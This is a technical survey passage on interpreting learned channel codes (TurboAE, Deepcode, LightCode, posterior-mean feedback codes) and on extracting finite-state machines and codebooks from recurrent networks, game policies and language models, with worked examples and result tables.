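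Their encoder is a function from five bits to three real numbers, one for each stream, so it can be written as a table of 32 rows and 96 numbers. It slides along the message like a convolutional encoder. Cross-entropy splits into a decoder term and the conditional entropy H(Uᵢ | Y), and the team used this to train the encoder separately from the neural decoder. They first adjusted the table to minimise the conditional entropy for 16-bit messages. At that length an optimal decoder can consider all 65,536 messages, so the encoder never had to adapt to an imperfect decoder. They then fixed the table and trained a neural decoder for 100-bit messages.

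| Training steps | Encoder | Decoder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained table | 500 | 300,000 | 300,500 |
| TurboAE-cont | 80,000 | 400,000 | 480,000 |

The encoder had converged after about 200 steps. Above 1 dB, the new code had a slightly higher BER than TurboAE-cont, and the gap became large above 3 dB. Below 0.5 dB, TurboAE-cont tended to be worse. Replacing the new code's neural decoder with BCJR hardly changed its BER.

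Devroye and colleagues could not find a table with as low a conditional entropy as TurboAE-cont's encoder. They suggest that 16-bit messages may have been too short, or that alternating between training the encoder and the decoder may help escape poor solutions. The window size could also be a reason, because TurboAE-cont uses all nine bits that its architecture allows. An exact table for one of its blocks needs 512 rows, so no 32-row table can reproduce it. The experiment therefore compares two sizes of encoder as well as two training methods.

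The same paper used Fourier coefficients to follow training. In several new runs of TurboAE-binary, parities of single bits dominated at the start and parities of more bits dominated later. In the examples shown for block 1, at most five of the 32 coefficients held 95% of the total at the end. The formula for the original block 1 implies that its five largest coefficients hold only about 80%. Training thus seems to favour functions close to a few parities, but how close varies from run to run.

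One possible reason is that parity functions are local optima, where any small change increases the loss. Using a BCJR decoder and 10-bit messages, the team gradually changed the encoder from one set of three parities to another and found that the loss rose as the encoder moved away from either set. However, this test covers only a few directions of change. When they started the trainable table at a parity function and minimised conditional entropy instead, the table quickly moved away from it.

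### Optimal decoding of shorter messages

Later work cast doubt on the suggestion that TurboAE owed its performance to its decoder. The 2022 swaps compared two imperfect decoders, so they could not show how well the encoder would perform with the best possible one. *Decomposing the Training of Deep Learned Turbo codes via a Feasible MAP Decoder* (Mulgund, Devroye and colleagues, 2023) tested this for 40-bit messages.

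Summing over all 2⁴⁰ messages would be too slow. Their decoder uses the junction tree algorithm, which eliminates message bits one at a time and keeps a table over only the remaining bits linked to those it has eliminated. For a single convolutional code these tables stay small, which is why BCJR is fast. The interleaver links distant bits, which makes the tables grow so quickly that the team could not decode the original 100-bit codes this way.

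With neural decoders fine-tuned for 40 bits, the original TurboAE codes had a higher BER than a standard RSC turbo code. With the optimal decoder, the same encoders had a lower BER than the standard code, which shows that the fine-tuned decoders were failing to use much of the information in the signal. This does not prove that the TurboAE encoders are better, because the standard code kept its iterative decoder. It is also unknown whether the original decoder wastes as much information at 100 bits, the length it was trained for.

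Mulgund and colleagues also trained a new TurboAE for 40-bit messages and tracked both terms of the loss. The loss often stayed nearly flat for hundreds of training rounds, then fell when the encoder suddenly improved, and the decoder adapted soon afterwards. The new code had a nearly optimal decoder but a weaker encoder than the original codes, and its BER was lower than theirs only below about 1.5 dB. An earlier training attempt had produced a worse code, mainly because of its encoder. The truth tables from 2022 therefore describe the result of one training run, and different random starting values may well lead to different formulas.

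Other versions of TurboAE change the architecture. Elfikky and colleagues describe TurboAE-MOD, which adds learned modulation. *MinGRU-Based Encoder for Turbo Autoencoder Frameworks* (2025) studies recurrent networks as the encoder blocks. A recurrent network carries a state from one position to the next, so its output can depend on bits arbitrarily far back in the message. This removes the fixed window that kept TurboAE from learning recursive codes, but that window also made a 32-row table possible.

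## Encoders with continuous inputs: Deepcode and other feedback codes

The KO and TurboAE encoders work only on message bits, so their modules can receive only finitely many inputs. An encoder with feedback also takes the channel noise as an input. Noise can be any real number and doesn't cluster around a few values, so neither an exact table nor a small cluster table works. Researchers who interpret feedback codes have mostly replaced the networks with short formulas.

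### A channel that reports back

On a channel with feedback, the receiver returns each value it receives before the transmitter sends the next symbol. If the transmitter sends xᵢ, the receiver gets yᵢ = xᵢ + nᵢ, where nᵢ is noise, and returns yᵢ over a link that may add more noise. If the feedback is noiseless, the transmitter can subtract xᵢ from yᵢ to find nᵢ exactly. Feedback is passive if the receiver returns the raw values and active if it processes them first.

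Claude Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback does not raise the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible on a memoryless channel, but it can make short codes far more reliable. The classical example is the Schalkwijk-Kailath scheme of 1966, which *LIGHTCODE* (Ankireddy, Narayanan and Kim, 2024) describes step by step. The transmitter maps K bits to one of 2^K evenly spaced numbers and sends that number. The receiver forms an estimate. The transmitter knows from the feedback what arrived, so it can compute the error in this estimate, scale the error up to full power and send it. The receiver estimates the error from the noisy result and subtracts it. They repeat this until they have used all N symbols.

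Each round divides the variance of the remaining error by 1 + S, where S is the SNR as a plain ratio. For one common choice of first estimate, the block error rate is

BLER = 2(1 − 2^−K) · Q(√(3S(1 + S)^(N−1) / (2^(2K) − 1))),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. With 3 bits at 0 dB, nine symbols give a BLER of about 0.0004, and a tenth symbol lowers it to about 0.0000007.

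The scheme is linear, and no linear code can achieve a positive rate with noisy passive feedback. This limit is a large part of why researchers turned to neural networks. Another option is active feedback. In the Modulo-SK scheme, the receiver amplifies its estimate and wraps it into a fixed interval before returning it, which reduces the effect of noise on the return link. *Simple Modulo can Significantly Outperform Deep Learning-based Deepcode* (2020) claims that this scheme performs much better than Deepcode. Deepcode's designers replied that the two schemes were designed for different settings, and Deepcode does use passive feedback.

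### From 50 hidden states to five

Deepcode sends 50 message bits in 150 symbols. In phase 1 it sends each bit uncoded, with 0 as −1 and 1 as +1 (the opposite of the convention for KO codes). In phase 2 a recurrent network produces two more symbols per bit, called parity symbols. At position i, the network's inputs are the message bit, the noise nᵢ added to that bit in phase 1, and the noise on the two previous parity symbols. It also passes 50 hidden states, each between −1 and 1, from one position to the next. The decoder is a larger recurrent network that reads the received symbols in both directions. The encoder and decoder together have over 65,000 parameters.

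Dividing each of the three noise inputs into 20 intervals would give a table of 2 · 20³ = 16,000 rows, before counting the hidden states. In *Interpreting Deepcode, a learned feedback code*, a team at the University of Illinois Chicago therefore started by reducing the size of the network. Only about 13 of the 50 hidden states had sizeable weights in the layer that forms the parity symbols, so the team trained new versions with 13 states or fewer. This worked better than two standard ways of compressing the existing network, including training a small network to imitate the large one.

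They settled on five hidden states and then pruned the encoder by setting its smallest weights to zero. The BER got worse only when they removed more than half of the 20 weights from inputs to states, or more than 60% of the 25 weights between states, which leaves 10 of each. With the remaining weights, three states depend only on the current bit and its phase 1 noise, and the other two depend only on the earlier parity noise and the earlier states.

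The five-state network is therefore a new code with Deepcode's architecture, and the evidence that it works like the original is indirect. Plots of the parity symbols against the phase 1 noise have the same shape for both codes. The team also compared influence lengths by shifting one input at one position and counting the positions where the parity symbols changed by more than 5% of the largest change.

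| Model | Phase 1 noise shifted by 1 | Shifted by 10 | First parity noise shifted by 1 | Shifted by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 states | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Retrained, 7 states | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Retrained, 5 states | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Large shifts have longer-range effects than small ones. At 0 dB the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so a shift of 10 never happens in practice, and even 3 is rare. The team based their formulas on the short range of small shifts, which kept the formulas simple but left out longer runs of unusual noise.

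### When the parity symbols carry the noise

For each value of the message bit, the part of a parity symbol that depends on the phase 1 noise is close to two straight segments, one flat and one sloped. The flat segment covers noise that pushes the received value further towards the correct side. Let rᵢ be 0 for such noise and nᵢ otherwise. The parity symbols are then

- first: e₁rᵢ − e₂(h₄ + h₅)
- second: −e₁rᵢ − e₂(h₄ + h₅).

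The hidden states h₄ and h₅ concern the previous bit. If that bit was 0, then h₅ = −1 and

h₄ = tanh(−k₁nᵢ₋₁ + k₂n′ᵢ₋₁ − k₃n″ᵢ₋₁ + k₄),

where n′ and n″ are the noise on the first and second parity symbols. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the previous bit was 1, then h₄ = 1 and h₅ takes the same formula with −k₄ in place of k₄. All the e and k are trained constants.

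The decoder uses the opposite signs in the two parity formulas. Their difference contains only rᵢ, and their sum contains only h₄ and h₅. From the received values y, y′ and y″ it computes

tanh(d₁yᵢ − d₂(y′ᵢ − y″ᵢ) − d₃(y′ᵢ₊₁ + y″ᵢ₊₁) + d₄)

with five different sets of constants, and a weighted sum of the five results decides the bit. A negative value favours 0.

In the example below, the message bit is 0, so the encoder sends −1. The constants are invented, with k₄ = 4, d₂ = d₃ = 0.5, d₄ = 0 and the rest equal to 1. The previous bit needed no correction, and the next pair of parity symbols arrives without noise. The estimates are the values inside the tanh.

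| | Helpful noise | Harmful noise | Harmful noise on all three symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 noise | −0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Received value | −1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Parity symbols sent | 0 and 0 | 1.4 and −1.4 | 1.4 and −1.4 |
| Noise on them | 0.3 and −0.4 | 0.3 and −0.4 | −1.2 and 1.3 |
| Estimate from this position | −1.85 | −1.35 | 0.25 |
| h₄ at the next position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Added to both next parity symbols | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
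| Final estimate | −1.85 | −1.35 | −0.65 |

With helpful noise, both parity symbols are zero, which leaves more power for other positions. With harmful noise, they carry the noise value so that the receiver can subtract it. In the last column, noise on the parity symbols spoils this correction, and the estimate has the wrong sign. h₄ moves away from 1 only in this case, and the next pair of parity symbols then corrects the bit.

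The complete model has 43 parameters, 12 of which divide the power among positions. The team trained them to minimise cross-entropy, not to match the network's outputs. They then swapped the model's encoder and decoder with those of the five-state network under noiseless feedback.

| Encoder | Decoder | BER at 0 dB | BER at 2 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 0.000064 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Formulas | Network | 0.000076 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
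| Network | Formulas | 0.000075 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Formulas | Formulas | 0.000076 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At 0 dB the formulas raise BER by about 19%, which is small for such a drastic simplification. How well this increase measures fidelity depends on whether the decoder network stayed fixed, as it did for the KO tables.

At 2 dB the formulas' BER is about 15 times lower than the network's, so they can't describe the network closely there. The exact factor is doubtful, since observing a hundred errors at the lowest BER would take about 175 billion bits. The plots also show a mismatch, because the trained network's bent curve flattens towards a straight line as the SNR rises, while the formulas keep the bend. The team suspects that training at high SNR produces too few errors for the network to learn the right shape.

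The constants are not unique either. Flipping signs in the formulas gives eight versions of the code, and after training, all eight had BERs between 0.000076 and 0.000080 at 0 dB. Another training run could easily produce a network whose states look different but serve the same function.

### Two hidden states that usually cancel

Recorded values of h₄ are nearly always close to 1, and those of h₅ close to −1. By the standard used to justify the KO tables, these two states look like ideal candidates to replace with constants.

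The team did not try replacing h₄ and h₅ with constants in either of its two papers on Deepcode. By the formulas, setting h₄ = 1 and h₅ = −1 at every position would make the term e₂(h₄ + h₅) always zero. The constants would reproduce almost every recorded value but delete the whole correction of the previous bit.

The loss would probably be large. Without that term, the code encodes each bit separately, with one symbol for the bit and two that carry the same noise value with opposite signs, which together amount to a single correction. Even a very power-efficient code for one bit and one correction (the PPV scheme described below) has an error rate of roughly 0.6% with the same total energy at 0 dB. The BER with the two states intact is 0.0076%, so freezing them would likely raise it more than fiftyfold, even with all the other constants retrained.

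An average error would not reveal this. If h₄ differed from 1 at 2% of positions, by 1 each time, the mean squared error of the constant would be only 0.02, even though the decoder is about to fail at those positions. A worst-case bound like the one for the KO tables is more useful here, because h₄ can fall almost to −1. KO(8,2) has no comparable problem, since even its rarest inputs appear in a modest sample.

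More clusters might help, since the departures could get their own centre. But a procedure that places centres where values are dense may well miss the departures, so one would have to check the BER as well as the fit.

### Longer runs of harmful noise

The five-state formulas are vulnerable to noise in later parity symbols. Suppose that in the last column of the example, the next two parity symbols receive noise of −1.2 and −1.1. The sum of the received symbols is then −0.5 instead of 1.8, the final estimate is 0.5, and the decoder gets the bit wrong after all.

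In *Higher-order Interpretations of Deepcode, a Learned Feedback Code*, Zhou, Devroye and colleagues (2024) found this pattern by collecting cases that the formulas got wrong and a seven-state network got right, with the same bits and noise. Of all the bits and noise values within four positions of the error, only the three noise values for the bit itself and the two for the next parity pair correlated noticeably with the true bit. K-means clustering of these five values gave one group of errors for each value of the bit, and in both groups the next two parity symbols had large noise of the same sign. They used clustering to sort the errors and did not replace activations with cluster centres.

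The seven-state network handles such cases with two more hidden states, h₆ and h₇. Both are normally close to 1 and enter the parity symbols with opposite signs, so they too usually cancel. When noise cancels a correction, one of them departs from 1 and the encoder repeats the correction one position later. Each also depends on the other's previous value. This link, which the team calls entanglement, limits corrections that spill over onto the wrong bit.

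Ablating the encoder shows how much this rare activity matters. Each encoder below was paired with a five-state decoder network at 0 dB.

| Encoder | BER |
|---|---|
| Five-state network | 0.000064 |
| Formulas without h₆ and h₇ | 0.000076 |
| Formulas with h₆ and h₇, not linked | 0.000014 |
| Formulas with h₆ and h₇, linked | 0.0000064 |
| Seven-state network | 0.0000054 |

Leaving out the two states raises the BER twelvefold. With a seven-state decoder, the formulas match the network even more closely. The first Deepcode paper gives a BER of 4.07 × 10⁻⁶ for the formulas and 4.05 × 10⁻⁶ for the network, a difference of about 0.5%.

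The improved encoder's benefit depends on the decoder. When Zhou and colleagues paired it with the earlier formula decoder, the BER was 0.000075, practically the same as for the simpler encoder. Someone who ran the ablation with that decoder would have concluded that h₆ and h₇ do nothing.

Letting the decoder use the parity sums one and two positions further ahead lowered the BER only to 0.000029. Neighbouring bits share these sums, so a correction meant for one bit also shifts the estimates of the bits beside it, even if those bits had hardly any noise. The team therefore built a two-stage decoder. The first stage estimates each bit from its own three symbols. The second checks how much the later sums change each estimate and, where the change is large, adjusts the neighbours to compensate. This lowered the BER to 0.0000086, about twice that of the complete seven-state network.

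The final model has 90 parameters. It still does worse than the original Deepcode at −1 dB, where long runs of harmful noise are more common, and worse than the 43-parameter model at 2 dB. With noisy feedback, the bend in the curve moves away from zero noise, and an extra constant for each bit value accounts for this.

### Codes that refine a single symbol

Later learned codes map a few bits to one number and refine it over several rounds, as the Schalkwijk-Kailath scheme does. One of them, GBAF, is built on the transformer architecture. It encodes 51 bits in groups of three and uses self-attention to let each group's symbols depend on the other groups. When Ankireddy and colleagues disabled the self-attention, the block error rate at −1 dB went from 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. When they also removed the position information, it was 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. Encoding the groups together evidently did not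 reduce errors, and this ablation led to the simplest of the later codes.

LightCode encodes three bits at a time with small feedforward networks. It has about 7,300 parameters, less than a tenth of GBAF's, and a lower block error rate (BLER). To interpret the encoder, its designers plotted the second symbol against the noise on the first. For the six inner values of the first symbol, the second is roughly a multiple of the noise. For the two outermost values, it is close to zero when the noise points outwards, because there is no neighbour on that side to confuse them with. Deepcode's encoder shows the same bend. For later rounds, the designers fitted linear formulas to the encoder's outputs, and the fit got worse from round to round. They did not put the formulas into the code and measure the resulting BLER.

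In *On non-linearities of simple learned AWGN feedback codes* (2025), Zhou, Devroye and colleagues made such a substitution for codes with two rounds. Their encoder represents the bend with two straight segments, and they derived its optimal decoder by hand. With two or three message bits, this code has two parameters and a BLER comparable to that of a LightCode with 6,736 parameters. In the Deepcode ablation, a weak decoder hid a good encoder, which cannot happen here because the decoder is optimal. The result does not cover the third and later rounds, where LightCode is hardest to describe.

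For a single bit, the team also noticed that the learned curves resemble a scheme that Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú had published in 2011, known as PPV. Write the bit as W = ±1, and let S be the log of the receiver's odds for +1 against −1 after the previous round. PPV sends

X = W·d / (1 + e^(WS)),

where d sets the power. The fraction 1/(1 + e^(WS)) is the probability that the receiver currently gives to the wrong value. If it gives the correct bit a probability of 0.9, the transmitter sends 0.1d in the direction of that bit. If it gives the correct bit only 0.2, the transmitter sends 0.8d. LightCode, PPV and the two-segment code had nearly identical error rates over two rounds, including with noisy feedback. This also weakens the common claim that learned codes cope better with feedback noise than analytic ones, at least for codes this small.

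### Similar shapes in other feedback codes

Two newer interpretations are based only on plots. In *Deep Broadcast Feedback Codes*, Malayter, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained codes for one transmitter sending to two receivers, with feedback from both. They plotted 1,000 points for a small case with one bit per receiver and three symbols. In two of the codes, the first symbol mainly shows whether the two bits are equal, and the second separates the cases the first left ambiguous. The second symbol also has the familiar bend, using almost no power on helpful noise.

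These plots hold the other receiver's noise at zero. This keeps them readable, but they don't show what the encoder does when both receivers need a correction at once, which is the situation that makes this channel different from two separate ones. Replacing the networks with piecewise linear functions and measuring the BLER would test whether the plots leave out anything important.

Ding and Shao (2026), in *Deep Variable-Length Feedback Codes*, trained codes that stop transmitting as soon as the receiver seems to have the message. These codes need 20 to 55% fewer symbols than existing learned codes for the same BLER. To see how the encoder works, they fixed the noise and 15 of the 16 groups of message bits, ran through all eight patterns of the remaining group, and recorded the symbol sent for it in each round. They conclude that the code has two phases, first sending information and then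 cancelling noise, and that it learned the strategy of Schalkwijk and Kailath in training, without that strategy being designed in.

The two-phase description of Deepcode is plausible, but its resemblance to the Schalkwijk-Kailath scheme is loose. Nearly any sensible feedback code has to send the message first and corrections later, and Deepcode's designers built this division into its architecture. The Schalkwijk-Kailath scheme is much more specific, making each later symbol a fixed multiple of the receiver's current error. Deepcode and LightCode both depart from this rule, since they send almost nothing when the noise is helpful. Replacing the network with the linear rule in later rounds would show how far the comparison holds.

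### The posterior-mean code

The Chicago team later published a code that needs no network at all. Zhou, Devroye and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Posterior-Mean Feedback Codes for AWGN Channels*, note that their earlier interpretations only approximate learned codes. The new encoder maps the message to one of 2^K evenly spaced numbers Θ and then sends, in round i,

Xᵢ = (λᵢ/Dᵢ₋₁) · (Θ − E[Θ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁]).

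The expectation is the posterior mean, the average of the possible values of Θ weighted by their probabilities given the signals received so far. Dᵢ₋₁ is the typical size of the difference, and λᵢ sets the power for the round. With noiseless feedback, the transmitter can compute the posterior mean too.

For two bits, the four values of Θ are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Suppose the receiver gives −1.34 a probability of 0.9 and −0.45 a probability of 0.1, so the posterior mean is −1.25. The difference to send is then −0.09 if −1.34 is correct and 0.80 if −0.45 is correct.

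The formula explains the bend that earlier papers only fitted. When Θ has the outermost value and the noise points outwards, the receiver is already almost certain, so the posterior mean nearly equals Θ and the difference is close to zero. The Schalkwijk-Kailath scheme uses a linear estimate, which outward noise pulls away from Θ, so it uses power to correct a harmless error. For a single bit, the new code is identical to PPV. Zhou and colleagues also prove that it uses the least power of any encoder that keeps the same equal spacing between possible symbols.

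With three bits and noiseless feedback, the code had a lower BLER than every other code tested, including LightCode, at both six and nine rounds. With nine rounds it has eight trained parameters, all of which control power. Each simulation ran until it had 100 block errors, enough to estimate the BLER to within about 20%.

The posterior-mean code outperforms LightCode, so it cannot be an exact account of what LightCode computes. The second-round curves of the two look alike, but nobody has tested the posterior-mean encoder with LightCode's trained decoder. The result does show that short feedback codes don't need any function that a network can represent but this formula can't. Some of the performance gap probably comes from training, because LightCode's BLER stops improving at high SNR, where training batches contain almost no errors.

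Noisy feedback breaks the scheme because the transmitter no longer has the receiver's posterior mean. The proposed remedy is active feedback, in which the receiver sends the posterior mean. This works for one or two bits, but with four bits at 0 dB and a feedback SNR of 20 dB the BLER is 0.037, because 16 values on one line lie too close together. A second version sends a different weighted sum of the message bits in each round and reaches a BLER of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ under the same conditions. For three bits and nine rounds, it performs better than a transformer-based learned code from 0 dB upwards but worse at −1 dB.

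The weights in those sums are trained (27 of them for three bits and nine rounds), which leaves a small interpretation problem. In a two-bit code with six rounds, the fourth round depends almost entirely on the first bit and the sixth on the second. The team has no theory of why training produces this pattern.

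## Lookup tables for the hidden states of recurrent networks and language models

Researchers were replacing neural networks with small tables decades before anyone trained a KO code. Most worked with recurrent networks like Deepcode's and treated all the numbers the network carries from one step to the next as a single vector, the hidden state. In a network trained on text or a video game, researchers can't use a classical algorithm to predict what this vector should look like, so any clusters among its values must come from training or, as one critic argued, from the clustering procedure itself.

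### From hidden states to a finite-state machine

The table that replaces a recurrent network describes a finite-state machine. Such a machine has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and input symbol. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) outlines a recipe that many extraction methods share. The experimenter

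- runs the network on many strings and stores the hidden state after every symbol
- groups the stored vectors into clusters, each of which becomes a state of the machine
- notes which cluster follows each combination of cluster and input symbol, and keeps the most frequent one if there are several
- merges states that no future input could tell apart.

The machine can then run in the network's place. It starts in the cluster that contains the network's initial hidden state, looks up one transition per symbol, and returns the answer for the last cluster it reaches.

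An invented example network decides whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. Its hidden state is a single number h, which starts at 0.5. After a 0, the new value is tanh(2h), and after a 1 it is −tanh(2h). A positive value at the end means "even". The string 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 gives the following values of h.

| Bit read | Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.50 | −0.76 | −0.91 | 0.95 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
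| 1s so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Longer strings give more values near 0.96 and −0.96, so the values form two clusters, which we can call Even and Odd. The string above shows three of the four possible transitions. It never has a 0 when h is positive, so the experimenter needs another string to complete the table.

| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
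| Odd | Odd | Even |

This table gives the same answer as the network for strings of any length. Since tanh keeps the sign of its input, all positive values of h stay positive after a 0 and turn negative after a 1. Each cluster moves as a whole, so it doesn't matter that h varies within the cluster. Such variation matters more in the KO tables, because there it directly affects the transmitted symbol.

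Tight clusters help the network resist noise. Near h = 0.96, tanh(2h) has a slope of about 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size with each symbol. If the factor 2 were 0.9 instead, the signs would still be right in exact arithmetic, but h would shrink to about 0.002 after 50 symbols, and slight noise could reverse the answer. The same four-entry table describes both networks, though only the first would work reliably in practice.

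### Kolen's objection

In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), Giles and colleagues divided the range of each hidden unit into equal bins. With two bins, a hidden state of (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0). Their networks were second-order, meaning the update multiplies the hidden state by the input, as in the parity example. Omlin and Giles later proved that such networks can stably hold a finite-state machine, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017).

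The usual test cases are the Tomita grammars, seven sets of binary strings. Grammar 4 allows every string that does not contain 000. Grammar 5 requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, so it combines two parity problems and needs four states.

*Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1994) argued that extraction can return a finite-state machine even when the network is not one. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering instead groups hidden states by distance, and nearby hidden states can lead to very different later outputs.

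One of his examples is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and drops its whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Suppose an observer records only whether the number is in the lower, middle or upper third. In the lower third, 0.10 moves to 0.20, which is still in the lower third, while 0.20 moves to 0.40, which is in the middle third. Every region has two possible successors, so the process looks random although its rule is deterministic. Smaller regions only delay the problem, because two numbers that start 0.001 apart are about 0.5 apart after nine steps. Keeping only the most frequent transition from each region would give a table with one successor per region, but the choice would be arbitrary because the two successors are equally common.

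Kolen also built a network with three hidden units that behaves this way. He started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of one another. By the seventh step some gave a different output from the rest, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the network's whole range of activity.

He also argues that the complexity comes from how the observer divides the space into regions. In his example, points move around circles at various constant speeds, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether each point is on the left or the right. The resulting sequences form a context-free language, which already requires infinitely many states. If the observer uses three regions instead of two, the same motion produces a context-sensitive language, a more complex class.

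Kolen acknowledged that his objection does not matter to an engineer who only wants a working machine and discards the network afterwards. In this report's terms, the objection concerns fidelity, not task performance.

### Noise, resolution and repeated extraction

One reply is that a network which has to work despite noise cannot depend on arbitrarily fine differences. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, developed a theory of when a recurrent network behaves as a finite-state machine. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, he showed that a network which performs such a computation robustly must divide its state space into separate regions. With a fine enough grid, extraction will then find the machine. In *Correction to Proof*| he later withdrew

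 the original proof of a corollary, that noisy recurrent networks can perform only finite-state computations, because it contained a technical error. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, prove a similar result for a broad class of systems with arbitrarily small noise. These theorems guarantee a finite machine but not a small one, and they don't apply to a network that only has to classify its training strings on a noiseless computer.

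Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, found a way to test whether an individual network is a finite-state machine. They trained networks with two hidden units on the Tomita grammars and extracted a machine from each network twice, using grids of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points. The number of states should level off as the grid gets finer if the network is a finite-state machine, and keep growing if it isn't.

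| Grammar | Training epochs | States, coarse grid | States, fine grid | Smallest correct machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |

All of these networks had learned to classify their training strings, but the ones for grammars 2, 3 and 7 had still not become finite-state machines after 10,000 epochs. Accuracy on the training strings therefore does not show which networks are finite-state machines. A network can also become one abruptly. Between epochs 371 and 372, the weights of the network for grammar 4 moved by a distance of only 0.004, and the extracted machine shrank from 2,564 states to four.

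The network for grammar 5 shows that visible clusters are not necessary either. Its hidden states look like scattered points, yet the fine grid gave a machine with seven states. Blair and Pollack's method divides the space according to what the network does next, and they prove that the resulting machine is exact once each region has a single successor for each symbol. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, also extract machines from a network's behaviour, ignoring its layout and weights. Such methods directly address Kolen's objection about distance.

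Wang and colleagues addressed Kolen's objection by repeating the extraction many times. For each grammar, they trained ten networks from random initial hidden states, then clustered each network's hidden states into 3 to 15 groups. On average, 75% of the 130 extractions per grammar gave a correct machine, and the lowest rate was 50%, for grammar 3. Many extractions failed because there were fewer clusters than the machine needed. The results show that extraction is fairly repeatable, but they don't quite test Kolen's argument. He was concerned with neighbouring states drifting apart inside one trained network, whereas Wang and colleagues compared networks trained from different initial hidden states.

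### Game-playing policies with a handful of states

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) applied the idea to networks that play Atari video games. These networks receive images instead of symbols from a short list, so both the images and the hidden states have to be clustered.

Koul and colleagues trained two autoencoders, one for the hidden states and one for the network's features for each image. Each autoencoder compresses its input into a bottleneck of units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, then reconstructs the input from them. They inserted these bottlenecks into the finished network and, where this lowered the score, trained the combined network further to imitate the original's choice of actions. They then recorded which bottleneck values occurred, tabulated the transitions and merged equivalent states. The rows below show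 the best-scoring of four bottleneck sizes for each game, or one of the best where several tied.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after | Distinct observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
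| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions, which is hard to notice by watching it play.

After clearing the first board, the Breakout machine loses points because it never presses the fire button needed to continue and runs out of time. Few recorded states come from that moment, so the autoencoder reconstructs them badly. Like Deepcode's rarely active hidden states, they affect performance far more than their frequency suggests. The Breakout score was only 32 immediately after the insertion and rose to 423 with further training, so the final machine describes the retrained network more than the original one.

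The Pong machine has one state for each of its three actions, and the current observation alone determines the next state. Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needs no memory. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) later reached almost the opposite conclusion about Pong in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, where they trained new policies and studied the large machines before any merging. They traced the Pong machine's only remaining decision to a tiny difference in the ball's position between odd and even rounds. When they forced the machine to take the same branch every time, it still scored 21, so it could play perfectly without any input from the screen.

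The two findings are compatible because the games were deterministic. If the same actions always lead to the same images, the elapsed time can be inferred from each image, and a table from images to actions works as well as an ordered list of actions. Danesh and colleagues' Pong machine had 383 states and 369 distinct observations, so most observations probably occurred only once. Merging can then reduce almost any fixed sequence of moves to one state per action. The apparent lack of memory results from the merging procedure and the game, much as Kolen had warned.

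All seven Atari policies that Danesh and colleagues studied could run without observations after this kind of pruning. The result did not extend to Lunar Lander, which has random elements. One Lunar Lander machine kept 184 decision points after pruning, and merging its states reduced the average score from 180 to 165. For a machine with a larger bottleneck, the score fell from 205 to 147. Merging should preserve behaviour on the recorded transitions, so the lower scores probably come from combinations of state and observation that the recordings didn't contain.

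### Codebooks trained into language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) gave each chosen layer of such a model a codebook, which is a list of stored vectors called codes. The codebook replaces the layer's activation vector with the sum of the few codes closest to it in direction. If it uses only one code, the rest of the model receives one entry from a fixed list, as with a cluster table.

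They inserted the codebooks into trained models and then trained the models and codes together. In the results below, the codebooks are in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and each codebook passes on eight codes.

| Model | Loss | Correct next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, children's stories, no codebooks | 1.57 | 59.3% |
| The same with codebooks | 1.66 | 57.9% |
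| 410 million parameters, Wikipedia, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| The same with codebooks | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 160 million parameters, Wikipedia, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |

The loss is the average cross-entropy per token. A loss of 2.41 corresponds to a typical probability of 9% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.74 to about 6.5%. Tamkin and colleagues describe the degradation as modest, which seems fair for the small model. For the larger one, the codebooks increase the loss about as much as replacing it with a model less than half its size would.

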